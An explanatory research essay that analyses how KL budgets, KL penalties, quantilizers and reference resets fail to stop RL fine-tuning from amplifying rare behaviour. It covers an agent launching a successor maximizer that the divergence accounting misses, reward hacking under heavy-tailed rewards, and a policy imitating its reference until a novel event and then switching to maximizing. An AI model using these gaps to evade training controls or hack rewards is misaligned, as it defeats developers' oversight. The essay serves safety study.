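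The largest ratio also determines the worst hidden harm. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's about a designer who knows only that the reference policy's average hidden cost, meaning harm that the score misses, is at most k, and not which outputs carry it. In the worst case, it all falls on the outputs that training has amplified most, so a policy whose largest amplification factor is A can incur a hidden cost of up to A × k. That is 2.7k for the quantilizer with q = 1/e and about 95,000k for the launching policy, even though the two have identical KL divergences. According to the theorem, the quantilizer gives the best guaranteed performance among policies with the same largest factor, provided that there is a limit on how much the score can underrate an output.

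One reason not everybody uses density caps is that they limit good rare behaviour as strictly as bad. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt in a million, a cap of 1 nat lets training raise that to 2.7 in a million, while a KL budget of 1 nat lets it reach 9.5%. Birrell and colleagues call such a cap an untenable restriction in many cases. Their example is a model of lithium-ion battery failures fitted to 124 recorded lifetimes. They want to allow for early failures possibly being far more common than the fitted model implies, which a cap would rule out in advance.

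A cap on the ratio of an episode's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model is also hard to verify. Developers can estimate a KL divergence by sampling episodes from the trained model and averaging the log ratios, but the episode with the largest ratio may never appear in the sample.

### Total variation is weaker still

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. (Van Erven and Harremoës use a version twice as large.) It is a natural measure of how often two policies would visibly disagree, but it is close to useless for rare events. A limit of 0.01 lets any behaviour gain a full percentage point, whether it goes from 50% to 51%, from one in a million to 1%, or from impossible to 1%. The KL divergence distinguishes these cases. Going from one in a million to 1% requires a KL divergence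 of at least 0.08 nats, and going from impossible to 1% requires an infinite one.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an optimizer under a total variation limit. The only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those that are optimal for the agent's objective, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. This is because moving 1% of the probability uses up the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the optimizer does best by moving as much as it can to the top-scoring action, however strange that action is. If the objective is flawed and its optimum is harmful, all of the permitted change goes towards the harmful action.

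Converting a KL budget into a total variation limit gives a much weaker bound on how common a rare behaviour can become. The usual conversion is Pinsker's inequality, under which the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For 1 nat, that is 0.71, so a one-in-a-million behaviour could reach 71%, compared with 9.5% under the budget inequality. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Pinsker's inequality is tight when two distributions differ evenly across the whole vocabulary and loose when the divergence is concentrated on a few tokens. A large increase in one rare behaviour is about as concentrated as a divergence can get, so the inequality is loose in this case.

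### Two thousand tokens later

So far, the budget has covered a whole episode. In practice, developers usually apply the KL term to each token, and a small divergence per token can add up to a very large one per episode. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the divergence of a whole sequence as the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If the mean is 0.01 nats per token and a response has 2,000 tokens, the total is 20 nats. Within that budget, a behaviour that the reference shows with a probability of two in a billion could become certain.

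The mean also doesn't show where in the episode the divergence occurs. A model could match the reference exactly for 1,999 tokens and depart from it only at the token that starts the search program. If the reference would choose that token once in a million times, always choosing it adds 13.8 nats to the total KL, or about 0.007 nats per token over the whole response. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune language models to consider the total KL.

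The per-token figure is even less informative for longer jobs. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens at a mean of 0.01 nats per token accumulates 2,000 nats, which rules out almost no change in behaviour. Staying within 1 nat over the whole job would require a mean of at most 0.000005 nats per token.

A cap on the divergence at each token has the same weakness, although it can overstate how far a model drifts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level study of how reinforcement learning changes language models, considers text generated by switching between two models. The first model generates a token where the divergence between their next-token predictions is at most ε, and the second generates it otherwise. The total divergence from the second model is then at most ε times the expected number of tokens that the first one generates. But where the models are already close, the divergence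 at those tokens is usually far below ε, so the total is far below this bound. Developers who want to know how much of a budget a model has used should therefore add up the actual divergences instead of multiplying the cap by the length.

Quantilizers have the same problem when the limit applies to each step. If each step can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, then T steps can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose each of forty steps offers two options that are equally likely under the reference, and only one of the possible sequences assembles a working maximizer. The reference produces that sequence about once in a trillion episodes. An agent with q = 0.5 can pick the better-scoring option at every step, so it can produce the sequence in every episode if the options that make it up score higher.

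Even a very lenient setting fails over a long response. With q = 0.99, the quantilizer discards only the worst 1% of options at each token, which costs about 0.01 nats. Over 2,000 tokens, the cap grows to about 540 million, which is enough to make a two-in-a-billion event certain, as a mean of 0.01 nats per token was.

### Averaging over situations

A KL divergence also averages over the situations the model encounters. Suppose research jobs make up one request in 1,000, and the reference model launches a maximizer in one of every million research jobs. The trained model launches one in every research job and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. Its divergence is then 13.8 nats on research jobs and zero on all other requests. Averaged over all requests, that is 0.014 nats, which would look like a small change in a training log.

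The same thing can happen within an episode, because the divergence at later tokens is weighted by how often the trained model reaches them. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) contrasts this with higher-order Rényi divergences. The rule for combining KL divergences across steps takes an expectation over the earlier steps, while the corresponding Rényi rule takes a supremum, the worst case. A per-step limit on a higher-order divergence therefore has to hold in every situation, including the rare ones where a maximizer would be most useful.

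Cohen and colleagues address part of this problem in how they define a KL constraint. They calculate the divergence separately for each possible sequence of observations and take the largest. If the request for research arrives as an observation, the model above has a divergence of 13.8 nats under their definition, however rare the request is.

### A successor costs only its launch

Their definition has a gap, though, when one of the available actions is to launch a successor. It compares the probabilities that two policies give to their own actions and contains no term for how likely the observations are. This is reasonable, because the policy chooses its actions and the environment produces the observations. An ordinary KL divergence over complete histories gives the same result:

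1. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations.
2. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy took it.
3. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel when we divide the history's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference.

Once a successor is running, its actions are part of the environment, so they don't add to the policy's divergence from the reference. Suppose a policy always launches a maximizer at its first step and then follows the reference exactly. If the reference would launch one with probability p, the total divergence is ln(1/p), regardless of how long the maximizer runs or how unlikely the reference would have been to take the same actions itself.

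The hospital rota example shows how much less divergence a model can incur by delegating. Suppose the highest-scoring plan involves 10,000 specific edits to staff records. If the reference would make each edit with a probability of one half, a model that always makes all of them has a divergence of 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900 nats, which any sensible budget would prevent. A model that always launches a search program to make the same edits has a divergence of 13.8 nats if the reference launches such programs once in a million episodes, or 4.6 nats if it does so once in a hundred. Any budget between the divergence from launching the program and 6,900 nats would therefore let the model always delegate to a maximizer, but not always make all the edits directly.

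All of this follows from the definition of the constraint rather than from experiments. In the experiments that Cohen and colleagues ran with budgets of 10 and 20 nats, the model had no maximizer it could launch.

Whether the launch counts against the KL budget only once also depends on what the reference policy would do afterwards. If the reference would notice the program and shut it down, leaving it running adds to the divergence. Suppose the reference would stop the program with a probability of one half at each of twenty check-ins. Leaving it alone every time adds 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, which doubles the total. A reference policy therefore offers some protection if it reliably cleans up after mistakes, but none if it carries on with whatever is already under way.

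*Mild optimization* proposes that an AI system's total optimizing power should include that of any process it sets off, even as a side effect. A KL budget doesn't count this. Developers could partly account for it when the successor is another copy of the same language model. The reference policy assigns probabilities to the copy's tokens too, so they could add the copy's divergence to the total. A search program has no obvious equivalent, because the reference policy assigns a probability to launching the program but not to each step of its search.

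A density cap also doesn't constrain what the successor does, but it limits how much more likely a launch can become. Under a cap of 1 nat, the expected harm from launches and everything that follows them can't exceed about 2.7 times its value under the reference policy, as long as the environment responds the same way to both policies.

### Permission and pressure

A KL budget gives the highest rate that a behaviour could reach through training, but the actual rate may be far lower, because training can use a large budget on a trivial change. If the reference model opens its answers with a particular greeting once in 22,026 episodes, a model trained to give it every time has used 10 nats, and its rate of launching maximizers may not have changed.

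Under ideal training, a behaviour becomes more common only if the reward favours episodes that contain it. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* shows that when every wording of an action earns the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions among those wordings, because changing them would add divergence without adding reward. The same reasoning applies to any distinction that doesn't affect the reward. If episodes with a launch score the same as comparable episodes without one, the best policy within the budget keeps their relative frequency unchanged.

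Rare behaviour also has to compete with improvements that require less KL. One nat can raise the launch rate from one in a million to 9.5%, or it can raise the use of a good working method from 37% to 100%. If a developer had to use the whole nat on one or the other, launching a maximizer would raise the average score more only if it improved the score by more than six and a half times as much as the good method does in each episode where it occurs. So when the budget is small, a rare behaviour needs a large advantage to receive any of it. The advantage could well be that large on a task like the forty-ward rota, where a search program may fill far more shifts than the model could fill alone.

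## Does a KL penalty stop the reward from pulling out rare behaviour?

When developers limit drift during reinforcement learning, they usually use a *KL penalty*, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, and not a hard budget. The model is then trained to maximize

average reward − λ × KL(π‖γ),

where π is the trained policy, γ is the reference policy and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. A budget limits how far the policy can move, whatever the reward. Under a penalty, the policy can move as far as the reward makes worthwhile, and another nat of divergence pays off if it raises the average reward by more than λ. A large λ therefore keeps rare behaviour rare, but a small one can make a one-in-a-million behaviour almost certain.

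### The best policy under a penalty

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple formula:

π*(a) = γ(a) × exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

Here r(a) is the reward for output a. Ideal training multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/λ), then divides by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof:

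1. For any policy π, the log ratio ln[π(a)/π*(a)] equals ln[π(a)/γ(a)] − r(a)/λ + ln Z.
2. Averaging over what π does gives KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖γ) − (average reward)/λ + ln Z.
3. Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives average reward − λ KL(π‖γ) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*).
4. The term λ ln Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π‖π*) is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

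In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the strength of the reward's evidence for each output, and π* is the posterior. They point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if there is only one. The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's variety.

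Under the Bayesian reading, training multiplies the odds of a launch by the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's launches, divided by the average over its other episodes. If every launch scores g more than every other episode, this ratio is exp(g/λ). A low prior is an obstacle, but the ratio grows exponentially with g, so a modest reward advantage can overcome it.

The same formula underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

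### A density cap that depends on λ

Suppose the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Then exp(r/λ) is at most exp(1/λ). Z is an average, over the reference's outputs, of numbers that are all at least 1, so Z is at least 1 too. It follows that

π*(a)/γ(a) ≤ exp(1/λ).

This is a density cap, like a quantilizer's. At λ ≈ 0.217 the cap is 100, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer. Halving λ squares the cap, so it rises from about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 to about 485 million at λ = 0.05.

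The worst case is a task where launching a maximizer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The best policy then launches at these rates:

| Starting probability | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 in a million | 22 in a million | 33% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.15 in a billion | 22 in a billion | 0.05% |

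For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the launch rate reaches 50% when λ falls to 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.072. If a developer lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.05 to speed up training, the model goes from launching a maximizer in one run in 46 to launching one in nearly every run.

As with any density cap, the behaviour's final rate is proportional to its starting rate while the final rate is still small, so extra testing before training is more useful than it is under a KL budget.

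On most tasks, amplification is below the worst case because ordinary methods also earn some reward. If r̄ is the reference's average reward, then Z is at least exp(r̄/λ), by Jensen's inequality. The amplification factor of an output with reward r is therefore at most exp((r − r̄)/λ), which depends on how far the output scores above the average. Suppose the reference's rotas in the hospital example score 0.6 on average and a maximizer's rota scores 1. At λ = 0.1, launches become at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely, compared with 22,000 times in the worst case.

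A pass/fail reward also limits how much more likely any output can become, regardless of λ. Dymetman shows that as λ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference conditioned on passing, which keeps the passing outputs in their old proportions and drops the rest. If the reference passes 20% of the time, each passing output becomes at most five times as likely, however weak the penalty, and the limiting policy is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.2. But on a task that the reference passes once in 100,000 attempts, the factor can reach 100,000. The limit is therefore loosest on the hardest tasks, which are also where handing the work to a maximizer is most likely to help.

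This limit also depends on the model being able to represent the conditioned reference, and real models can't represent every distribution. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the conditioned reference, a small λ favours policies that concentrate on a few passing outputs. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which pass, one policy roughly keeps the reference's proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and passes 98% of the time. When λ is below about 0.064, the second policy does better on the penalized objective. It makes that single output almost five times as likely as under the reference, whereas conditioning would only double its probability.

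There is some evidence that real training roughly follows the formula. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in two simple tasks, with eight and twelve possible states. The changes in each choice's probability after training correlated with the formula's predictions at 0.76 in one task and 0.89 in the other. But to fit the data they had to assume a coefficient about three times the nominal one, so the model moved less than it would have under ideal training. They drew 4,096 samples from each state in each round, which is far too few to check the formula for a one-in-a-million choice.

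### When the reward has no maximum

The cap of exp(1/λ) requires a bounded reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies unbounded rewards. It writes the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are an example. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, Z is infinite for every λ, so the formula for the best policy no longer applies.

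Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case some policy achieves an average reward above any target while its KL divergence stays below any positive limit, however small. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes from the reference's. Such a policy therefore earns as much reward as anyone could ask for and does no more good than the untrained model. Their construction takes four steps:

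1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the reference's probability of producing an output with a reward above t.
2. Raise the total probability of those outputs to c/t, for some number c, without changing their relative proportions. Scale down everything else to compensate.
3. Each of those outputs earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/F(t)]. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

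Suppose F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the chance of an extreme reward from one in a billion to 1%, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it needs to raise the chance to only one in 100,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. In both cases, the average reward rises by at least about ten. If the reward is light-tailed, with F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires about ten nats at any high threshold.

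As the threshold rises in this example, the amplification factor grows from ten million to ten trillion, but the final probability falls from 1% to one in 100,000. The theorem therefore shows that a KL penalty can't make up for a badly flawed reward, but it doesn't show that rare acts become common. Whether the remaining probability matters depends on what the extreme outputs do and how much people use the model. The probability also doesn't have to be tiny. Kwa and colleagues suggest that if developers fix the KL divergence, a model with an already large reward may gain more by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers than by hacking less often.

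Such a policy would also be hard to spot. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, originally claimed that it could be impossible to distinguish from the base policy by its behaviour. A commenter objected that the model would have to produce some extreme episodes during training to learn from them, and that their enormous rewards should make them trivial to catch. The post now says "difficult" instead of "impossible", which seems right for current training, where developers can log every reward. The post also distinguishes the problem from a treacherous turn, in which a scheming AI chooses when to strike, because the theorem doesn't require a model to understand its situation.

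### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Light-tailed errors in the reward can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

It matters a lot whether the error is independent of utility. In one of the paper's counterexamples, utility follows a bell curve, and only mediocre outputs, with utility between −1 and 1, have any error. That error averages zero but varies more widely than utility does. Nearly all of the very highest scores therefore come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores brings average utility back to zero, even though both utility and error have light tails.

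To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, which are networks that score text according to predicted human preferences: a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly like a bell curve, and therefore light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

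They also used an optimization method to search for text that Starling would score very highly. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can gain enormous reward with very little divergence. However, the search covered only a small fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

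These models scored chat responses. According to the blog post, heavy tails should be much more likely where rewards depend on real-world outcomes, such as a trading agent's profits. Developers can rule them out by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but a trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A bounded reward can also be wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI judge that awards high marks to wrong answers with particular formatting. A penalty limits how far the model moves towards such answers, but doesn't make the judge more accurate. For this reason *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge".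 Like a density cap, a penalty holds back good changes as well as bad ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept the penalty coefficient on a small language model and found that stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration.

### How strong are penalties in practice?

Published recipes for training reasoning models use tiny KL coefficients. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001. For a reward between 0 and 1, the cap would then be e¹⁰⁰⁰, a 435-digit number, which is effectively no restriction. If all other episodes scored the same, a launch that scored just 0.014 more would go from one in a million to about 50% under the best policy. DeepSeek's algorithm also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of 16 answers. For a pass/fail reward, this at least doubles the range,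 which further weakens the penalty.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), says that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Other recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty isn't necessary because a model learning to reason at length can diverge a lot from the initial model. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows DAPO. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools as they reason, sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.0. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples, and explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result.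 They add that dropping it risks reward hacking when the grader is a reward model or another language model.

With λ at zero, nothing in the objective favours the reference model. Dymetman notes that under a pass/fail reward, every policy that always passes is then equally good. A model that passes every test by launching a maximizer scores the same as one that passes them all without launching anything. Which model results from training depends on the algorithm's details and on what the model happened to try.

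Liu and colleagues, however, kept the KL term because it made training more stable and stopped the model from settling too early on a narrow set of outputs. They suggest the case for removing it applies mainly to models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard algorithm collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, and its errors rose during training. But that term penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch of answers, so it limited how far each step moved the model without holding the model near its starting point.

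*Clipping*, which most of these recipes keep, has the same limitation. It removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple, usually 1.2, of its value in the policy that generated the current batch. *DAPO* argues that this holds back unlikely tokens, since a token at 1% can only rise to 1.2%, and raises the multiple to 1.28. These increases compound from batch to batch. A token that starts at one in a million and rises by the full multiple each time could approach certainty after 76 batches at 1.2, or 56 at 1.28. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* allowed a multiple of 11, at which six batches would be enough.

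These figures come from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* states that the makers of leading reasoning models conceal key training details, so closed models may have been trained with stronger penalties or none.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference during training. Liu and colleagues found that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as a model improves, so the model learns less and less. They therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, usually when progress stalled or validation scores fell, and restarted the optimizer. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference every 400 steps, and its R1-Zero model trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such intervals.

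After a reset, the penalty measures drift from the new reference only. If each round reaches its best policy, the effect on the original reference γ is easy to work out:

1. The first round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ) and renormalizes.
2. The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by exp(r/λ) again, for a total factor of exp(2r/λ).
3. After m rounds the total factor is exp(mr/λ), which is what a single round with a coefficient of λ/m would give.

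Song and Zhu use the same rule, since they refresh the reference between rounds. The cap after m rounds is exp(m/λ), so three rounds with a cap of 100 each give a total cap of one million.

In the worst case, where only launches earn a reward, three such rounds take a one-in-a-million behaviour to 50%:

| Round | Launch rate at the end | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
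|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0004 nats | 0.0004 nats |
| 2 | 0.99% | 0.04 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 3 | 50% | 1.6 nats | 6.2 nats |

A developer who looked only at the penalty term would see almost no drift in two rounds and a moderate amount in a third. Even added together, the three readings come to about 1.7 nats, well short of the true 6.2.

Real training falls short of this ideal, but its effect still accumulates over rounds. Song and Zhu trained for eight rounds with a coefficient of 0.375. For a reward between 0 and 1, that means a cap of about 14 in one round and about 1.8 billion after eight. The effect they measured was weaker, equivalent to about 1,100 after eight rounds for one task and 500 for the other, but still far above the one-round cap.

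The full factor applies only if every round rewards the same behaviour. If three rounds use three different rewards, the exponents add, so a behaviour rewarded in only one round gets only that round's boost. With a pass/fail reward, the original reference's success rate also limits ideal training, so if that reference passed a task 20% of the time, no output becomes more than five times as likely after any number of resets. With a coefficient of 0.001, resets make little difference to the guarantee, because the cap was already far too high to rule anything out. Resets matter most to a developer who chose a strong penalty to keep rare behaviour rare. That developer could keep a copy of the original reference and measure the total divergence from it, even after the penalty switches to a newer one.

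## What if the reference model only imitates the policy people trust?

Budgets, penalties and density caps all limit how far training can move a model from its reference policy. But the behaviour people consider safe, the *trusted policy*, is usually that of human demonstrators, and the reference is a pretrained model that only imitates it. If the imitation gives some probability to acts that no demonstrator would commit, the fine-tuned model can commit them and still stay close to its reference.

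In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is dangerous. The title is their summary of what a KL limit against a trusted policy is meant to achieve. If the trusted policy never does something, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it never does it either, but a KL limit against an imitator of the trusted policy doesn't give the same protection.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

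Suppose ward managers never launch a maximizer when they fill a rota. An imitator trained on their work launches one in 1% of episodes, and reinforcement learning then happens to leave the imitator unchanged.

- The trained policy's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, because the two are identical.
- The managers' divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.
- The trained policy's divergence from the managers is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

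The paper's two-line counterexample has this form, and it works however small the 1% becomes.

Pretraining allows such gaps because it minimizes the managers' divergence from the imitator, which is an average over what the managers do. An imitator that gives zero probability to something they do has infinite error, but giving 1% to something they never do adds only 0.01 nats.

More data narrows the gap between the imitator and the trusted policy in situations that recur. If a manager has faced the same choice a million times and never launched anything, a sensible imitator will assign a probability of roughly one in a million to a launch next time. The imitator has no such record to rely on in a situation that has never come up.

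### After an unprecedented event

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a form of Bayesian prediction in which every computer program is a hypothesis about what comes next. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. Programs that predict the data well then gain weight, and the imitator's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

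Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the opening of a forty-first ward, and let U be the reward. The proof shows that once E happens, the imitator gives usable probability to maximizing U:

1. Take any program s that predicts the managers' behaviour. Make a modified copy, s′, that runs s until E happens and afterwards searches for the actions that score highest on U, stopping just short of the best achievable score.
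2. The copy is only k bits longer than s, where k covers the descriptions of E, of U and of when to stop searching. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−k times that of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true for every program s. When E happens, the copies together therefore hold at least 2^−k of the total weight.
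5. From then on, all the copies predict the same near-optimal policy. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−k times the probability that this policy gives it.
6. The log ratio between the near-optimal policy and the imitator is never more than k bits, so the KL divergence can't be either. A bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

If k were 20, a model could switch to near-optimal pursuit of U using 13.9 nats, about as many as it takes to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. The total doesn't grow with the length of the episode after the switch. The limit in step 5 applies to every course of action, not only to an average, so even a density cap would permit the switch if it allowed an amplification factor of 2^k.

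### What the bound depends on

In full, the theorem states that some policy scores above any target v below the optimum, with a KL divergence from the imitator of less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator's model assigned to the history so far.

- K(U) is small for a crude reward such as the number of shifts covered. A faithful account of everything a hospital cares about would take far more bits, so the rewards that are most dangerous to maximize may also need the least divergence.
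- K(E) is small for any event that is easy to describe, such as the arrival of a particular date.
- K(v × ξ(h)) is the length of the number that tells the search when to stop. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of history.
- The constant d covers the code that joins the pieces together. It depends on the programming language but not on the reward, the event or the data.

More training data therefore barely helps. A thousand times as much history adds only about ten bits, or 7 nats, to the bound. Data that includes E would help with E, because it would show how the managers respond, but there is always another simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as the events. Reaching step one trillion, for example, is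 unprecedented when it happens and takes very few bits to describe. Unless the task is urgent, an optimizer can imitate its reference model until such a moment, using almost none of its KL budget, and then switch to a different policy.

The theorem doesn't specify how large k is. A budget of 20 nats covers about 29 bits, which seems very little for code that recognizes an event, computes a reward and runs a search. The true figure could be lower than the bound, since a program that predicts human text well already contains much of what its copy needs. On long jobs, the budget may cover even a large k. The 2,000 nats in the earlier example of a 200,000-token job would cover nearly 2,900 bits.

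### The silent teacher

To look for this effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Pretrained Mixtral, an open language model, was both the student and the reference policy for the teacher, which they trained with reinforcement learning. After each of the student's replies, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

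They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the teacher found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and raised the budget gradually during training, to 20 nats in three experiments and 10 in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the teacher earned much less reward than in the others.

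With 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce empty turns. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or produce empty turns reliably, but it used almost all of the 10 nats to make empty turns more likely, with moderate success.

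Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After a few empty turns, more of them are likely under Mixtral itself, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. The policy in the proof similarly diverges once and then follows a pattern that is likely under the imitator.

Longer conversations didn't reduce the effect. When the researchers retrained the teachers on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget, the average divergence per token halved, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The lower average therefore didn't mean that the teacher acted more like the reference model in this respect.

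GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The share of comparisons won by the policy with more KL to spend was low in every case:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against pretrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against pretrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

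The 95% margins of error were between two and five percentage points, so an AI judge clearly preferred the less optimized teacher each time.

All this shows that a KL budget can permit bad behaviour. It is less clear that it also shows a gap between Mixtral and the people it imitates. The paper's argument is that 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference shows it at least once in about 22,000 episodes, and it seems implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." That is persuasive for a behaviour that becomes nearly certain, but the 10-nat teacher was only moderately successful. 10 nats is enough for a policy to fall silent in half of its episodes even when the reference does so once in two billion, and few people would have firm views about how human teachers behave in cases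 that rare.

The researchers also acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether pursuing a goal counts as simple. In their theory, near-optimal policies are simple because "maximize this reward" has a short description. Silence is probably close to optimal in their setup, but it would be simple under any reward. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that reinforcement learning finds simple, undemonstrated behaviour in an imitator.

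### From silence to maximizers

Goal pursuit matters most here because the copies in the proof are maximizers. An ideal imitator of the managers assigns probability at least 2^−k to maximizing after an unprecedented event E, even if the managers would never build a maximizer or act as one. The model may not need to build a successor, since it can do the searching itself. If launching a search program is easier, a policy that launches one after E also has a short description, so the same argument applies.

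This also undermines the testing described earlier. Each modified copy behaves exactly like the original until E, so three million clean runs without E can't lower a copy's weight relative to the original's.

A strict density cap still limits how much the imitator's mistake can grow, but it no longer guarantees that actions the managers never take will remain impossible.

### Is a real model anything like the ideal one?

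No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on it the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that become more careful and open-minded. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds another argument, citing research suggesting that large neural networks favour simple explanations in a similar way to Solomonoff induction, and that this may be why they work so well.

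But the proof needs more than a preference for simplicity. Step 3 requires the imitator to keep exact weights for hypotheses that have never affected its predictions, and nothing in the training of a neural network forces it to do that. A network might extend the managers' habits past E with far more or far less confidence than the ideal imitator. It will never be completely certain, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability, but researchers would have to measure how large that probability is after a novel event.

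The experiment can't settle this either. It used one pretrained model, one artificial reward and a teacher with a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's activations. The researchers agree that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly.

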